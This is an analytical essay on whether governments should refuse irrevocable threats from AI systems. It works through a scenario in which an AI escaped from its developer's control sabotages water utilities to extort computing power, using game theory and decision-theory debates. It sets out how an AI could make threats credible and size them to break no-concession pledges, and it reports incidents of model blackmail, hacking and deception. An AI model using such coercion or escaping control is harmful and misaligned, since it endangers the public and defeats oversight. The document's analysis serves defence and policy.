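# Irrevocable threats by AI systems: whether to refuse when refusal sets off the harm

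## Threats, commitments and why refusal usually works

An irrevocable threat is one that its maker can no longer call off. The usual defence against threats is a refusal policy, which is a standing rule, known in advance, against making concessions to them. The rule deters threats because nobody gains from threatening a party that will not concede. It stops working if the threatener has already arranged for the harm to follow a refusal automatically, and AI systems may have unusual means of arranging this.

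Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control and writes to a government to demand a large amount of computing power. The AI says it has planted software in the networks of the country's water utilities, and that in ten days this software will destroy their control systems unless it detects that the computing power has arrived. The AI adds that it has left itself no way to stop the software. If the message is true and officials refuse, the destruction will happen whether or not the AI still wants it. Should they refuse?

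### Threats, warnings and offers of trade

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone (the target) unless the target meets a demand, where the speaker would not otherwise want to do the harm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) described the threatened act as one the speaker "would manifestly prefer not to do". He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to do the harm anyway and is only pointing this out. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but most landowners who say they will shoot are making a threat, because they would rather not do it.

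A policy of refusing threats has no effect on warnings. For example, an AI system might say it will move its work abroad if electricity prices rise, because the move would then save it money. If prices rise, it will move even if the government is known for refusing threats, since it was not trying to extract a payment.

Offers of trade are harder to separate from threats. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she presses the button, and in that respect the deal resembles a sale. The essay distinguishes trades from threats by comparing each to a "default option", roughly what each side would have done in pursuit of its own interests. A trade leaves both sides better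 off than the default, whereas a threat makes the target choose between two outcomes that are both worse than the default. Alice would not have pressed the button by default, so she is extorting Bob.

It is sometimes unclear whether something counts as a threat, because that depends on what would happen by default. The essay's own hard case is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency, which is technically extortion of anyone who would by default have walked past. Similarly, an AI system that schedules a hospital's operations might say it will stop unless it gets more computing power. This is a threat if the default is that the system works, and a wage negotiation if it isn't, and people could reasonably disagree about which default applies. The message about the water utilities is clearly a threat.

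A concession is whatever the target gives up because of the threat, whether that is all or part of what was demanded. A commitment is a step that binds a party to a later action by removing or penalising the alternatives, and it is irrevocable if that party cannot undo it. A threat is credible to the extent that the target has reason to believe the harm will follow a refusal. By making a commitment, the threatener hopes to make the threat credible.

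As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI system making an irrevocable threat, but models have made ordinary threats in tests. Some of the 16 models in a stress test by the AI developer Anthropic resorted to blackmail (Mawson, *AI breaks through to the other side*, 2026). Researchers still use this kind of test. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a reply as blackmail only if the model contacts a person and makes a leak conditional on what that person does. In the summer 2026 incidents that reached real companies and people, no system offered to hold back harm in return for a concession. An OpenAI system hacked another company on its own (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026), and a model created fake identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code (CBS News, *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, 2026).

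### What binding changes

A small game models the structure of the water utilities case. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, and for most purposes only their order matters.

| Outcome | Target | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the harm follows | −100 | −2 |

Carrying out the threat (execution) leaves the AI slightly worse off, because the attack uses up its hidden access and gives investigators something to trace. This loss is the execution cost, *c*, set here at 2. Sending the message loses the AI nothing, and a target that complies is assumed to be spared. This last assumption matters because if the planted software were going to attack either way, complying would leave the government at −110 instead of −100, and it would do better to keep its computing power. Schelling observed that massive retaliation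 may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies.

An AI that has not bound itself to carry out its threat can still drop the matter after a refusal, which leaves both sides at 0. Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then what each earlier player would do on foreseeing it. The AI decides last, and it drops the matter because executing the threat would give it −2 rather than 0. The government foresees this and refuses, since it would lose 10 by conceding and loses nothing by refusing. The AI foresees the refusal in turn, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

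Refusal usually works because carrying out a threat after a refusal costs the threatener something and gains it nothing. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who can bind itself neither to carry out the threat after a refusal nor to hold off after a payment. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener anything, the threat extracts no money. They also modelled a threatener who would profit from doing the harm, which makes the threat closer to a warning. In that case, if the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener does the harm. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may pay, because the prospect of the next payment gives the threatener a reason to wait.

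If the AI binds itself before it writes, it can no longer drop the matter, so a refusal leads to (−100, −2), with the target's payoff first. The government concedes because −10 is better than −100. The AI therefore makes the threat, since giving up the option to back down gets it +10 instead of 0.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives another example of this effect, in which two players move in turn and would ordinarily get 2 each. The second player can do better by binding itself in advance to a reply that would leave both with nothing if the first player makes its preferred choice. The first player then settles for 1, and the second gets 3. In the ordinary analysis this is an "incredible threat", because a player who was not bound would never carry it out, but binding makes it credible. If the threat succeeds, the threatener never has to carry it out,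 so the damage it would do to the threatener is not in itself a reason to disbelieve it.

The commitment need not be absolute. Schelling worked through cases in which a party only attaches a penalty to backing down, and asked how large the penalty must be. In the game above, any penalty over 2 is enough, because an AI that would lose 3 by backing down would rather carry out the attack and lose 2. An AI can therefore make its threat credible either by destroying its own means of stopping the attack or by raising the penalty for backing down. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists both methods, as reducing one's freedom of action and manipulating future payoffs, and adds the manipulation of risk. He also rejects the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the other side more than it hurts the one carrying it out. If the AI can no longer stop the planted software from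 firing when the government refuses, the government faces the same choice between −10 and −100 whether the AI would lose 2 or 200 from the attack.

Human threateners have always had trouble binding themselves to carry out a threat. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of doing so, and that most of the available methods are ambiguous or unsure. A kidnapper can swear that he will kill the hostage, but he can still change his mind. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post of June 2026, DiGiovanni argues that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments unavailable to humans. For instance, a system could hand later decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a fixed way, and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings could be used to prove to others that the commitment is real. He is writing about bargaining between AIs, and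 officials reading a message about their water supply may have much less evidence to go on. That affects whether they believe the commitment, but not what follows if it is real.

### Two stable outcomes

So far the government has decided how to answer only after the message arrives. A refusal policy moves that decision forward, to a time when the AI can still take it into account. Each side then has two options, and the payoffs are again written (target, AI):

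| | AI makes no threat | AI makes a threat it cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Target yields to threats** | (0, 0) | (−10, +10) |
| **Target refuses threats** | (0, 0) | (−100, −2) |

An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory) if neither side could do better by changing its choice while the other side keeps its own. Two of the four cells are stable outcomes.

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. In the first, the AI knows that the target refuses, so it makes no threat. Threatening would take the AI from 0 to −2, and the target would still get 0 if it switched to yielding. In the second, the AI knows that the target yields, so it makes the threat. Holding back would take the AI from 10 to 0, and refusing would take the target from −10 to −100. The other two outcomes are unstable. If the target yields but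 the AI makes no threat, the AI would do better by threatening. If the AI threatens and the target refuses, each side would have done better by choosing differently.

Better information does not determine which of the stable outcomes to expect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution even in this idealised case. The threatener might see that the target will never pay and give up, but it is about as plausible that the target sees that the threatener has verifiably bound itself, and pays. The order of commitment matters more. If the AI binds itself first and the government chooses afterwards, backward induction leads to the threat and the payment, so the peaceful outcome requires the government to commit to its answer before the AI binds itself.

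The parties may also fail to reach a stable outcome. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume they will, since each may be wrong about what the other has committed to. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how this could happen between two AIs, with each locking in a demand for 60% of some resource before it can check what the other has done. A government that adopts a refusal policy in the same week that an AI plants its software would face much the same problem, and the payoffs would be (−100, −2).

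The table also shows that, whether or not the AI makes a threat, refusing never leaves the target better off than yielding. With no threat, both give the target 0. With a threat, refusing gives −100 and yielding gives −10. The value of refusal comes entirely from the AI foreseeing it and deciding not to make the threat. Schelling made this point about any show of obstinacy, writing that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the committed threat arrives.

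A refusal policy is therefore a commitment of the same kind as the threat it opposes, because the government announces that it will do something it would rather not do when the time comes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that commitments can serve to coerce others or to defend against coercion, and asks which ones AI agents should be able to make. Like a threat, a refusal policy has to be credible. An AI that expects officials to give way when they see the number 100 will not be deterred just because the government has a stated policy. Announcing the policy in public helps somewhat, because a government that then pays loses face as well as the money. Making concession impossible is more effective. Schelling's example is a traffic officer whose tickets carry serial numbers and allow no erasures. Once the officer has written down the licence number,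 before speaking to the driver, he can't cancel the ticket, so the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him.

Once the officials have received the message, their policy has failed at its only purpose, which was to make the message not worth sending. The AI may not have known of the policy or believed it, or it may have planted the software before the policy existed. The officials are now in the right-hand column, where paying is better by every number. But if they always pay in that situation, they never had a refusal policy, and an AI that could predict this had good reason to send the message.

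This puzzle has four main answers. The target can refuse anyway, on the grounds that a policy of refusal deters nobody if the target abandons it when tested. It can concede, because the harm is now real and it is too late to deter this threat. It can follow a rule, fixed beforehand, of conceding only sometimes, so that threats do not benefit the threatener on average but some irrevocable threats end without disaster. Or it can change beforehand what a refused threat destroys, for example by adopting a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the target cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests this approach in agents built on language models.

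## The case for refusing even when the threat will be carried out

The officials who received the message about the water utilities can no longer deter the threat, and paying would leave them 90 units better off than refusing. People who would refuse anyway accept these numbers, but they think the officials should instead compare being a government that pays when it receives such a message with being one that doesn't, and count how often each kind of government receives one.

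Yudkowsky and Soares built a general theory of rational choice around this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). One of their examples resembles the water utilities case, because the threat is already in motion and whoever made it cannot stop it.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

Decision theorists mostly agree that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. In causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its act would cause. In evidential decision theory, it asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken a given option. In functional decision theory, it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. It counts everything that depends on that procedure, including any accurate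 prediction someone has already made of its choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will give the same answer for that sum, although neither affects the other. They think a decision and a good prediction of it are related in the same way. The predictor has already worked through the reasoning that the agent is now going through, so they think it is a mistake to imagine the decision coming out differently while the prediction stays the same, even though nothing travels back in time.

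The case for refusing is easier to accept in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory sees nothing to gain by paying once it is safe in the city. It can foresee this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without it. An agent that would pay gets the lift. Many people think paying is the sensible choice, even though the money no longer buys anything. An agent that refuses blackmail likewise accepts a loss that has become pointless, because agents who would accept it get better treatment beforehand.

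### Mechanical blackmail

In the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. It stops only if the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the demand. The target has now received the demand.

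Causal and evidential reasoners both pay. The program is running, so they see a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, which is why she blackmails them. An agent that follows functional decision theory gets to the opposite answer in four steps:

1. My decision is what my procedure outputs when I have received the demand. The blackmailer worked out that output before she started the program.
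2. Suppose the output is "pay". Then she predicted payment and started the program, and I lose $1,000.
3. Suppose the output is "refuse". Then she predicted refusal and never started the program, and I lose nothing.
4. The second supposition turns out better, so I refuse.

The third step is the strange one, because the agent supposes that the demand never came even though it has received it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the agent is ignoring evidence. The agent uses the demand to identify which question to answer, namely what to do on receiving a demand, but can't learn from it what it would have received if its answer had been different. If the blackmailer never errs, an agent that refuses never gets a demand, so this situation doesn't arise.

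An agent that would refuse can still be blackmailed if the blackmailer sometimes errs. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, and that she always blackmails an agent that would pay. The average losses under these assumptions are below, with a higher error rate added for comparison.

| Agent's policy | Chance of being blackmailed | Loss if blackmailed | Average loss |
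|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse, blackmailer never errs | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse, 0.09% error rate | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| Refuse, 0.11% error rate | 0.11% | $1,000,000 | $1,100 |

At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing is still slightly cheaper than paying. The two policies cost the same at 0.1%, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent should pay if the rate is higher, but one copy of their paper gives the higher rate as 0.011%. This must be a slip, probably for 0.11%, because refusing at 0.011% would cost only $110 on average, giving the agent even more reason to refuse.

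At the 0.09% rate, an agent that receives the demand knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the program will run. It refuses anyway and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result. They point out that even causal and evidential reasoners would pay in advance for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. They argue that if it would have been rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act as though one had, and that this avoids the foresight and expense that binding requires.

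*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* adds an analogy with air travel. People who boarded a plane that crashed were not foolish to board it, because flying was a sensible choice given what they knew. The analogy supports choosing a policy of refusing, but it is a weaker reason to stick to that policy, because the target can still avoid the harm by paying, while the passengers had no way out once the plane was falling.

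### When refusing costs less than yielding

The same calculation works for other threats. Let *D* be the cost of meeting the demand and *H* the harm from execution. Let *r* be the probability that someone threatens a target known to yield, and *q* the probability that someone threatens a target known to refuse. The threats counted in *q* are unresponsive, because they come whether or not the target is known to refuse. Yielding costs *rD* on average and refusing costs *qH*, so the target should refuse when

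*qH* < *rD*, or equivalently *q*/*r* < *D*/*H*.

In the water utilities case, *D* is 10 and *H* is 100. If *r* is 1, refusing is the better policy as long as *q* is below 10%. At a *q* of 5%, a refusing government loses 5 on average and a yielding one loses 10. At 20%, the refusing government loses 20 on average, while the yielding one still loses 10. If yielding governments are threatened only half the time, the threshold falls to 5%. If *q* equals *r*, refusal deters nobody, so it makes sense only when yielding would do more damage than the threatened harm.

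The threatener has some control over this, since it chooses *D*. With *q* at 5% and *r* at 1, an AI that demanded 4 instead of 10 would be asking for less than the average loss of 5 under a refusal policy. A government that applied the rule consistently would give in, so an AI that understood the rule would keep its demands small.

Nobody has measured *q* for threats by AI systems, because no irrevocable threat by an AI is on the public record. An AI that models its targets well and wants to avoid wasted effort would rarely threaten a known refuser. Errors, threats set up before the AI learned of the policy, and threateners that don't consider the target's policy would all raise *q*. I am not confident whether it is above or below 10%.

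The two sides disagree about which probability to use in the formula. Before any message arrives, *q* might be 5%. Afterwards, the probability that this government faces a threat is 1, and the officials are comparing a loss of 100 with a loss of 10. Functional decision theorists use the earlier probability even after the message has come, while their critics use the later one.

### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

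The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would send no signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Being the kind of person who refuses might have prevented the blackmail, but the victim can no longer choose that ("Not being blackmailed isn't on the table").

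Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also grants that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory. But he prefers to judge a theory by how well its followers do in each decision they face, however they came to face it. By that test, the person who pays does far better.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns this complaint into the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right box. She would have put no bomb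 there if she had expected the agent to choose the left one. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses the left box and burns to death, because agents who would choose that box nearly always find no bomb and save $100.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recasts this example as ransomware. An extortionist predicts whether a company would pay to recover its data, and leaves alone the companies that would refuse, because a failed attack wastes effort and attracts the police. A company that refuses gets hit only when the prediction is wrong. The essay argues that critics and defenders disagree because critics judge the one bad case while defenders judge the policy, and it doubts that the word "rational" can settle which is correct. Refusal looks more reasonable in the ransomware version, but partly because the extortionist has a reason to avoid companies that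 refuse, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no motives at all. A government therefore needs to know whether an AI would lose enough from a failed threat to avoid threatening those who refuse.

The theory is also incomplete. To compare "pay" with "refuse", the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no satisfying account of how to reason from such an impossible supposition, and that working out which things in the world depend on a decision procedure is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so without such an account the theory could be made to support any choice. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that the theory makes no definite recommendation in almost any case, and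 says that no academic decision theorists accept it.

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't reproduce the target's reasoning and might go by the target's nationality or past behaviour. On what he considers the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats such a prediction as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. If the AI expected payment because governments in the region have usually paid, it was not modelling these officials, and on MacAskill's reading the theory would advise them to pay. The argument for refusing applies best if the AI predicted the officials' reasoning in some detail, and its message does not show whether it did.

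*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a fix that avoids impossible suppositions. The agent starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for evidence that some other process, such as a predictor's simulation, matches its own decision procedure, for instance by checking the predictor's record in randomised trials. It departs from the causal choice only if acting on the match would leave it better off, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. This theory is more usable, but I think it would often lead to giving in, because officials with one message and ten days can't run trials on the AI that sent it.

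### Threats that ignore the target

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer consults a prediction before she acts, so a target who would refuse is unlikely to be threatened. Another threatener might ignore what the target would do. Participants in this debate compare such a threatener to a stone with a threat written on it. People get out of the way of a boulder rolling downhill because it will keep coming whatever they do. But if targets give in only to threateners who ignore their likely response, then threateners gain by ignoring it. An AI could do this by not modelling the target at all, or by handing the threat to something that can't change course. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

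Defenders of refusal reply that an irrevocable threat differs from a natural boulder if someone made the threat to profit from it. Refusing to move out of a boulder's way does not reduce the number of boulders, because nobody sends them. But if someone made a threat because they expected targets to give in, the target should refuse just as it would if it were dealing with the maker directly. Some defenders would let the target give in with a probability low enough to keep the threat unprofitable. On this view, a threatener gains nothing by making itself unable to react to refusal, because it chose to do so in response to how targets behave.

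This works well against a maker who had a particular target in mind, but less well against one who thought only about targets in general. Suppose an AI sends the same automated demand to 200 water utilities because it expects most of them to pay. It would have sent the demand to any one of them even if that utility had a reputation for refusing. For that utility the threat is unresponsive and belongs in *q*, even though the AI hoped to profit from it. Refusal would discourage such mass demands only if many of the 200 refused.

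Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting together in cases like this. They imagine ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all ten know that they follow functional decision theory, each votes because each knows that the others reason the same way. But two hundred utilities with different managers, finances and legal advice may not reason the same way. A utility that refuses on the assumption that the others will too could lose its control systems without preventing any threats.

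Training might leave an AI with a fixed habit of making threats and carrying them out, even if no one intended it or expected to gain from it. The defenders' reasoning implies that a target should give way to that AI as it would to a boulder. But officials would have trouble telling it apart from an AI that had adopted the habit on purpose, and an AI that wanted their money would have good reason to pretend its habit was an accident of training.

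Anyone who defends refusal must also explain why the target's policy of ignoring the threat should prevail over the threatener's policy of ignoring how the target will respond. The mechanical blackmail example can't settle this, because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer predicts the target's response before deciding whether to make the threat.

### Whether a government can be this kind of agent

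The agents in these examples have a single decision procedure, which the predictor knows. A government decides how to answer a threat through arguments among ministers, advisers and lawyers, and its answer may change after an election. To be deterred, the AI must predict that these particular people will refuse while the water supply is at risk.

How sure a threatener must be of payment depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail would gain $1,000 from a payment and lose $1,000,000 from a refusal, so she goes ahead only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. Even a slight reputation for refusing would deter her. The AI in the water utilities case gains 10 if the government pays and loses 2 if the government refuses, so the threat is worth making whenever the AI thinks the chance of payment is above one in six. A government that would refuse four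 times out of five would still receive the threat, and would then usually suffer the harm.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows for agents who can't just adopt the best policy. A stranded hitchhiker may be unable to appear perfectly trustworthy at will, but might become willing to pay by dwelling on gratitude towards the driver. Schwarz similarly suggests that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse on ordinary causal reasoning, and that blackmailers who know this will leave that person alone.

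An institution can imitate pride by punishing officials who pay. But conceding leaves the government 90 units better off than refusing, so officials who share its interests would refuse only if they expected a penalty worth more than 90 to them. The AI needed a penalty of only a little over 2 to make its threat credible. Removing the officials' authority to pay would make a penalty unnecessary, but a legislature that can forbid payment may also be able to permit it again within ten days.

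*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating functional decision theory, which its supporters discuss on the forum LessWrong, as a theory of commitment rather than a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. I think this is the better way to apply it to governments, and critics could accept much of the result. Bentham's Bulldog grants that being disposed to refuse can be beneficial, but maintains that paying is rational once the blackmail has happened. People who draft laws choose dispositions for the officials who will later apply them. If they expect *qH* to be less than *rD*, and can make a refusal policy both binding and known, then causal decision theory also favours adopting one.

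That leaves officials who have already received the threat and have no policy that binds them to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent doesn't need such a policy, because it will do whatever it would have committed to in advance. This could be true of a computer program whose code the threatener has read. Human officials would have to believe that the AI had foreseen their reasoning, and then refuse because of that belief, even though refusing would lose them the water supply.

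Officials would also be making the choice for other people. In mechanical blackmail, the same agent suffers from refusing and benefits from being known to refuse. When a government refuses, everyone it protects benefits from the deterrence, but the utilities' customers lose their water. Those customers at least had a chance to object if the government adopted its refusal policy openly beforehand, but not if officials refuse based on a theory after the threat has arrived.

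## The case for conceding once the threat is locked in

Once the AI in the water utilities case has given up its means of stopping the software, only the government can prevent the attack. Schelling compared this kind of position to a legal doctrine about accidents called the "last clear chance". Each party to a collision has a last moment when it can still prevent the crash, and one party's moment may come sooner than the other's. If a driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the driver on the crossing road sees this, the second driver has to yield. Schelling thought a commitment in bargaining works the same way, by leaving the last clear chance with the other side.

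He was describing a tactic, not assigning blame. The speeding driver is still at fault, and so is the AI that made the threat. People who would concede say only that fault doesn't change what happens next, since a driver who keeps going because the other had no right to speed will still crash.

Schelling also noticed that after a threat has failed, but before anyone carries it out, both sides would like to undo the commitment. The attack would leave the AI worse off by 2 and gain it nothing, so an AI that was sure officials would refuse would want to tell engineers where it had hidden the software. Officials should ask it to. But the AI would rather have the payment, and it will hold out as long as it thinks officials might give in. It may also have arranged to know nothing useful, since any visible way out would have made the threat less believable. The case for conceding applies only after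 asking has failed.

### Why a causal reasoner pays

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called counterfactual blackmail, in which an AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher obtains the AI's source code, which lets him or her predict its actions perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only once quite sure that the AI will pay.

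The case has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, but the demand is two thirds of the harm instead of a thousandth. An agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because the virus is already deployed and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a defect, because the researcher deployed the virus only after predicting that the agent would pay.

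The theory favors refusal if the choice comes earlier. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal reasoner designing an agent for this situation would build one that refuses. If the reasoner learned that someone was about to steal its own code, it would give up something of value for a chance to bind itself to refuse. They take this as a sign that the theory is unstable, since an agent following it would choose to replace it. Its defenders see two different decisions, because binding before the theft changes what the researcher will find in the code, while refusing after the virus is deployed only makes the loss larger.

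Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, explains how someone can wish they had been bound without acting as if they were. In the puzzle, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the person to leave a second, smaller prize. He accepts that anyone who hears of this beforehand and can bind themselves to leave the smaller prize should do so. But binding turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On his view, a rational agent might end up leaving the smaller prize but could not rationally decide to.

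The same reasoning applies to governments. Schelling mentions that a law in England long ago made it a grave offence to pay off pirates raiding the coast. A causal theorist can support that law and still think that a town without one should pay when the pirates arrive. If the town refused, it would suffer the same harm as a town bound by the law, without having had the protection the law might have given it.

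Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives an example in which refusal has already benefited the victim. Two people live on a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other a slave. The victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a single coconut. Parfit accepts that the disposition was worth acquiring, but denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition and die.

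Not everyone accepts this division between binding and deciding. Some defenders of standard decision theory hold that a disaster doesn't count against a rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, the extra threats that followers of causal decision theory attract count against the theory. Causal theorists could accept this and still say that someone who has already received the threat should concede.

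Schwarz also doubts that refusers always fare better overall. He imagines a second predictor that rewards the same people the first one penalises. Similarly, an AI might target governments that have a law against concessions, perhaps to discredit such laws, which would make *q* higher than *r*. One reader replied to Schwarz that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right for most threats made for gain, since a threatener who wants money has little reason to seek out those who won't pay.

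The advice to bind early also has a weakness. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, retro blackmail, in which the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code when the agent gets its chance to bind itself. A causal reasoner sees no point in binding itself then, because nothing it does now can alter the copy. Depending on how it models the copy, it might even pay $49 million to avoid being modified. A government faces a milder version of this problem if an AI has learned from old records how governments behave. A new law against paying will deter that AI only if it hears of the law and changes its forecast.

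### When the stakes outweigh deterrence

A causal reasoner can still refuse for the sake of deterrence, but only if refusing now will prevent later threats. In the water utilities case, refusing loses 90 more than conceding. If each later threat would lead to another concession of 10, refusing has to prevent at least nine of them to make up the difference. If the threatened harm were 10,000 instead of 100, it would have to prevent at least 999.

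Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, makes this argument about agents who care only about consequences. Such an agent won't hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it expects that giving in will lead to more bullying. In most ordinary situations, the stakes are low enough that reputation matters more than the loss from refusing once. If the stakes are high enough, or if reputation matters little, the agent gives in.

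The threshold from the previous section, *q*/*r* < *D*/*H*, gives the same result for policies chosen in advance. The table keeps the demand at 10 and assumes that a government known to yield always receives the threat, so the average loss from yielding is 10 in every row.

| Harm if the target refuses (*H*) | Refusing is better if *q* is below | Average loss from refusing if *q* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
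| 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

At a harm of 10,000, a refusal policy is worth having only if fewer than one in a thousand governments known to refuse would be threatened anyway. Mistaken predictions alone could push the rate above that. Functional decision theorists should also hesitate to adopt a refusal policy against threats this large, because the table uses the same probabilities they do, those from before any message arrives. This part of the case for conceding therefore doesn't depend on causal decision theory.

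In the most extreme case, the harm would destroy the target country, so a reputation for refusing threats would be of no use to it. Its refusal might benefit other governments, but few of its citizens would accept losing their country for that reason.

One problem with the argument from stakes is that it works best when no similar threat will follow, and governments can rarely be sure of that. Schwarz stipulates that his blackmail victim will never face anything similar again, but officials dealing with software that can copy itself have no such assurance.

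The other problem is that the threatener chooses the demand. Suppose an AI knows that a government will concede to any demand smaller than the threatened harm. If it threatens a harm of 10,000, it has no reason to ask for 10 when it could ask for 9,000. With a demand of 9,000, refusing becomes the better policy whenever *q* is below 90%. So a large harm favours yielding only if the demand stays small in comparison, and a reputation for yielding gives threateners a reason to raise it. Officials who have already received an irrevocable threat at least know what the demand is. If it is 10, the fact that the AI could have asked for more is no reason to refuse.

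### Why pledges never to negotiate break

Governments that promise never to negotiate with hostage-takers have often negotiated. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the model. The government first chooses how much to spend on protection, and more spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking hostages and of getting what they demand, and attack if they expect to gain. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

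When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know how much harm keeping it will do, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. If they capture someone important enough, refusing does more harm than conceding, and the government regrets the pledge. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it was best when the government made it but isn't best when the time comes to follow it. Terrorists who understand this may attack in the hope of capturing someone important enough that the government will concede.

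Sandler and Arce say the pledge works only if terrorists believe it, the government knows beforehand what the consequences of refusing would be, the terrorists can gain nothing except through concessions, and protection is good enough to stop them from taking hostages. They doubt all four conditions. A fanatical group, for example, may want publicity or martyrdom and attack even if it believes the pledge, which makes its threats unresponsive to the pledge. They also give examples of governments going back on the pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot.

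An AI could exploit this weakness more deliberately than a kidnapper can, because it may be able to choose how much harm to threaten. Suppose a government that broke its pledge would lose standing worth 50. Conceding to a demand of 10 would then bring its total loss to 60, so it would refuse if the threatened harm were below 60 and concede if it were above. An AI that had worked this out would threaten a harm of 100 rather than 40, so the pledge would protect the government from small threats but give the AI a reason to make large ones.

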